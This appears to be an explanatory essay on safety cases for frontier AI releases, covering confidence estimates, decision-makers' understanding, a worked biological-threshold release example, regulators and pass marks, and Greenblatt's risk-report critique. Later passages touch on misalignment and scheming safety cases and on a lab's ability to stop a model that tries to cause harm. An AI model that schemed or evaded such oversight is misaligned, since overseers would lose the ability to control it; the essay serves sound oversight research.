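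### How confident should the reader be?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a small part of the cyberattack argument. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a reader had to be about 99.3% sure of each one. If the components are independent, the reader multiplies the seven probabilities, and 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. SRI's method, which adds up the doubts, gives about the same answer.

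A full safety case has many more components, and some of them are forecasts of what people will do under pressure. Nobody can honestly be 99.3% sure of most such forecasts. A lab can ease the problem by giving several independent arguments for the same claim, so that the claim can stand even if some of them fail.

The researchers also had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, play experts and estimate how likely eight defeaters were to hold. On 100 past forecasting questions, this panel had been better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. It gave similar answers each time the researchers repeated the exercise, which they count as an advantage, although a panel can be consistently wrong. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, even though these included problems as different as hidden cyberattacks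 and biased evaluators, so it may have barely distinguished between them.

Professional safety case writers are sceptical of such numbers. In interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one favoured them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found the numbers hard to justify, but they think that producing them improves the argument.

A confidence figure can also hide a lab's best estimate of the risk. A lab might be 90% sure that the risk of catastrophe is no more than 1%, which sounds reassuring and may be easy to defend. But if the risk would be 30% in the remaining cases, the overall estimate is about 3.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%). Most of that comes from the cases where the claim is wrong, and a lab that reports only the original claim leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how wrong a claim might be as well as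 how likely it is to be wrong.

### Does the person who signs understand the case?

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) argue that a good safety case is no longer fair evidence that its writers understand the system, because AI can write a coherent document that nobody at the company really understands. Pressure to release quickly makes this problem worse.

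One proposed remedy is a signed statement by the decision-maker, who must show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each, they should be able to reason through the main points, explain them, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge them and say how to revise them. To test this, the decision-maker could be asked to defend the case without AI assistance or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument.

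Nobody can master every detail, so decision-makers may rely on experts if they say where they do so and why. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive may need to know only the result of a virology test, not how the test works, but shouldn't sign off without knowing whether the model's safety filters were on during it.

The proposal also lists warning signs that a safety case is too polished. Its writers may have left out awkward facts, smoothed over disagreements among experts, or made the argument work only by defining the system narrowly. Checking for these signs is useful to a reviewer and addresses the gap between a defensible document and a best estimate more directly than a confidence score does.

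The evidence so far is a 12-week trial in which a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The search for doubts changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent throughout the company to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements also forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the analysis themselves.

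But the team designed the tests of understanding without running them, so nobody knows whether they can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has only rehearsed it. The team also looked for signs of over-polishing in its own case and found none, but a team with an over-polished case would probably report the same. Because the proposal builds on Bloomfield's own method, an independent trial would be more convincing. That trial would also have to deal with a problem the paper leaves open, which is that a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

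### One release decision, made twice

A hypothetical lab plans to release a model on June 1. The model may have crossed a biological weapons threshold, meaning it could replace scarce specialists. The lab's policy calls for wider filters if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is at least 20%. Before testing, staff estimate that chance at 30%, based on earlier models.

The lab has two tests. The first is a set of virology questions, on which 90% of models past the threshold would score highly, but so would 60% of models short of it. The second is a research design task that normally needs a specialist. If testers have two days to draw out the model's best work, 40% of models past the threshold would still fail, along with 90% of the others. If they have three weeks, the failure rates are 10% and 80%. The model scores highly on the virology questions, and the calculation assumes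 that the two tests make independent errors:

| Evidence in the estimate | Chance that the model has crossed |
|---|---|
| None yet | 30% |
| Failed two-day task, virology score left out | 16% |
| Failed two-day task and high virology score | 22% |
| Failed three-week task and high virology score | 7% |
| Passed three-week task and high virology score | 74% |

In the late version, the lab asks one member of the model's team to write the safety case on May 18. The model has already failed the two-day task, and the writer knows that the chief executive wants to launch. The writer decides that the virology questions test only textbook knowledge, mentions the score in an appendix and leaves it out of the estimate. The estimate is 16%, so the lab releases the model with ordinary filters. Including the score would have raised the estimate to 22% and led to wider filters. Every fact in the document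 is true. An outside reviewer who receives it on May 28 might object, but there is no time for a longer test.

In the early version, the lab starts in January, while it is still training the model. Two assessors, who have no say over the launch, record an estimate of 30% and a range from 1% to 75%. The range is wide because they expect to learn a lot from the tests. They write down both tests and how much each result will count. The lab names its reviewers, and an independent fund pays them. A second team starts writing the case that the model is dangerous, and soon points out that a dangerous model would fail the two-day task 40% of the time. The lab still has time to plan a three-week task instead.

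After the virology score, the assessors raise their logged estimate from 30% to 39%. If the model then fails the longer task, the estimate drops to 7%, and the lab can defend ordinary filters much better than the person who wrote the case late could. If the model passes, the estimate rises to 74% and the lab needs wider filters. Executives still make the decision, but they must do so with the assessors' figure, the countercase and the reviewers' comments in front of them.

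Among dangerous models with high virology scores, the late process lets 40% through with ordinary filters, and the early one lets through 10%. But the early process puts wider filters on 20% of the models that don't need them, compared with 10% for the late one. Much of the benefit comes from having time for a better test, which would help even if accountability had no effect on how people think.

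The failure rates are invented. A real lab would have to guess them, and the two teams would probably disagree. It is better for them to disagree in February, when they can still improve the test, than in the last week of May.

### Regulators, pass marks and deadlines

Regulators can't hide their views completely, because companies need to know what the law requires. But they can publish the standard of evidence without hinting at whether they expect a particular model to meet it. A regulator could also announce that it will rerun some of a lab's tests but choose which ones later, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. Labs will still learn over time what their regulator tends to accept, so this protection is only partial.

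Setting pass marks early also creates commitments that people may later defend. Anthropic partly intended this. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original idea was for a company to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. But a company can also avoid that embarrassment by changing the standard. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing the protections.

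Some changes to the pass mark are necessary, though. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues against rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A lab could allow changes only before the results arrive, have someone outside the launch team approve them, and report the result under both the old mark and the new one. Committing to a pass mark is less dangerous than committing to a conclusion, because staff who defend the mark may have to accept that the model failed.

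A risk estimate with no consequences is easy to ignore, but severe consequences give people a reason to distort it. Small, gradual consequences can do the same. German banks understated risk even though their capital requirements rose only gradually with their estimates. It is probably safer to attach consequences to estimates made by people whom those consequences don't affect. At a minimum, executives who go ahead despite a high risk estimate should have to explain why in writing. Their explanation would mostly be defensive bolstering, but they couldn't change the estimate because it would already be on record.

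Deadlines are the most serious practical problem. Bowman's report took six months, but some labs release a new model every two months. A lab can keep one permanent safety case and update whatever has changed, though it may then carry old mistakes forward. It can also save the full process for models near a threshold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. If a lab still can't finish in time, it has to delay the release or admit that it went ahead without a complete case.

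### Do safety cases deserve priority?

Greenblatt thinks labs should focus on risk reports instead. He says that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their thinking, especially since the company probably won't stop if they can't make the case. He would rather have them collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. The report wouldn't need to state an overall level of risk.

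Greenblatt also sets out the main counterargument, which concerns the burden of proof. Labs can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Missing evidence counts in favour of release if critics have to find convincing evidence of danger, but against it if the lab needs a convincing safety case before it can proceed. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that a bad safety case would alarm people enough to force a pause.

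Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to late, confirmatory ones. A reader commenting on his essay objects instead that calling the document a risk report would hardly make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers. No experiment has compared writing a safety case with writing a risk report in a lab. The name probably matters less than whether the writers have to argue the case for danger as strongly as the case for safety.

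Anthropic already combines safety cases with risk reports. Bowman called the pilot report a first attempt at a misalignment safety case, but Anthropic named it a risk report because the field can't yet match the rigour that "safety case" implies elsewhere. The writers had hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model lacked dangerous abilities, that it had no bad intentions, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried to cause harm. None was strong enough alone, so they defended a few dozen smaller claims and used them to assess each route to catastrophe. Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report if the report also criticised it.

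Customers have a separate reason to want a lab's safety case, since they can use it to build their own. The RobotCorp team tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case on scheming, but the case relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. RobotCorp's limit on losses was also far lower, at $10 million rather than the $1 billion that DeepMind's outside reviewers had used. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want labs to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of car and railway parts already do, so that customers can reuse those claims in their own safety cases.
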